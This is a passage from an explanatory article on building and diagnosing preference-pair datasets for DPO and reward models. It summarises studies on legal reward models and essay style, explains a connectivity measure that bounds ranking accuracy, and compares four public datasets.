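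The same pairs would remain if the team ran these checks in another order, but the number of judge calls and the diagnosis could change. Running the swap test first would take 10,000 extra judge calls instead of 5,500. Starting with the human sample would be worse. If the labels are right on 98% of the pairs the policy has already learned, but on only half of the near copies and half of the pairs whose verdicts flip, people would agree with the judge on about 74% of a random sample, and the team might well decide to buy a stronger judge. But better labels could not make 4,500 of the pairs informative, and only about 72 of the 300 human verdicts would concern the 2,400 pairs that turn out to be usable.

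Of the removed pairs, the 2,200 with unstable verdicts and the 900 with a length problem are worth relabelling, but the 3,000 that the policy has learned need replacing.

Finally, the team trains on the 2,400 pairs twice, once with DPO and once with SFT on the chosen responses. This step comes last because a control run on all 10,000 pairs would combine the effects of every problem in the dataset. If DPO now gains five points and SFT gains one, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses was useful, but the other pairs had diluted its effect.

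### What two real datasets yielded

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They combined each question with six sets of passages, three of which contained the answer. Four models responded to every combination, giving 2,400 responses and 3,600 possible comparisons. A judge recorded whether each response answered or declined, and rated the answers for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. Each pair of responses was compared on these criteria in that order, and the first difference decided the preference. Ties were common, and only 1,220 pairs (34%) remained, of which 940 were used for training.

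In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, one response answered and the other declined. The preference depended on correctness in only 56 pairs and on completeness in 38. The responses in the answer-or-decline pairs also differed greatly in length. Preferred answers averaged 94 tokens, against 11 for the rejected refusals, and preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens, against 104 for the rejected answers.

Training Ministral-8B on the original pairs raised its ranking accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues then had a copy of Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses to a similar length, and training on the rewritten pairs brought accuracy to 81.8%. Both results come from 280 development and test pairs, which cover only about 20 questions.

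That gain may be overstated, because the evaluation pairs had gone through the same rewriting and the model may have partly learned to recognize the rewriter's style. A test on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law avoids this problem. A version of Ministral-8B that had also trained on general pairs improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on this test, but two Qwen models gained less than three points.

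Franzone and colleagues used SFT on the chosen responses as a control for DPO. On 156 test pairs, ranking accuracy was 56.4% before training, 58.3% after SFT and 91.7% after DPO. Ranking accuracy depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, which DPO trains directly and SFT does not. The comparison shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses taught the model to rank these pairs, but they did not test whether the model wrote better legal answers.

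Qian's study was much smaller. Qian wanted to make essays by a Chinese language model with 0.6 billion parameters sound less like AI writing. The model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, and Qian matched essays of similar length to form 382 pairs. A judge assessed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gave the same verdict on 307 (80%). Qian used 240 of these, from 24 prompts, for training and held out the other 67.

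The first run used only 89 pairs. In 24 comparisons from eight prompts, its essays scored 83.3% against the original model's, counting ties as half (95% interval 71% to 94%). The judge model that had labelled the training data also scored these comparisons.

After training on all 240 pairs, the median essay length then fell to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The shorter essay had won in 68% of the pairs that passed double judging. Adding a lightly weighted SFT term raised the median to 156 characters, compared with 237 for the original model, and the score was 77.1%. In a direct comparison, the model trained on 240 pairs scored 47.9% against the one trained on 89, with an interval of 28% to 68%. The extra pairs produced no visible gain, but 24 comparisons were too few to detect a modest one.

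A high yield is poor evidence of a good dataset. Qian's pairs passed at more than twice the rate of the legal pairs, but the model trained on them still learned to write too little.

### Do the pairs link the responses that matter?

Sometimes the labels are right and the responses differ, but the model still ranks new responses badly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace this to two quantities. The first is the margin, which here means the true reward gap between the responses the model will have to rank. A wide gap survives small errors in the learned scores. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores of those responses:

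$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores a function gives the two responses in a pair. If two functions differ on the test responses but give the same $\Delta$ for every training pair, $\lambda$ is zero and researchers cannot tell the functions apart by collecting more of the same data.

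Suppose responses vary only in length and correctness, and in every training pair, as in the South African one, the chosen response is one unit longer and one unit more correct. A reward for length and a reward for correctness then fit the data equally well, and connectivity is zero. If the correct response is instead the shorter one in a share $s$ of pairs, with $s$ at most a half, connectivity rises to $2s$, provided the two features are independent and have unit variance among the test responses. Raising $s$ from 5% to 10% doubles connectivity, while collecting twice as many pairs with the same $s$ leaves it unchanged.

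The theorem combines the two quantities. For any gap $k$, ranking accuracy is, with high probability, at least

$$\Pr(\text{true gap} \ge k) - \frac{E}{k^2\lambda}$$

where $E$ shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, 60% have a gap of at least 1, and $E/\lambda$ is 0.05. The first threshold guarantees 70% accuracy and the second 55%. If connectivity halves, both guarantee only 50%.

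In tests on synthetic data, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Using only very easy or very hard rejected responses lowered connectivity. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

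| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Connectivity is not yet a precise enough measure for choosing between similar datasets.

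Real datasets often contain few direct links between responses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 97% of the 22,756 prompts in its HelpSteer3 training data had only one distinct pair of responses. Such a pair doesn't show how either response compares with a third, so the model has to infer that from other prompts.

Pukdee and colleagues say that finding practical ways to raise connectivity is still an open problem. In the meantime, a team can label a few hundred pairs from the prompts it cares about, compare the reward model's accuracy across types of prompt and response, and collect its next pairs where accuracy is lowest.
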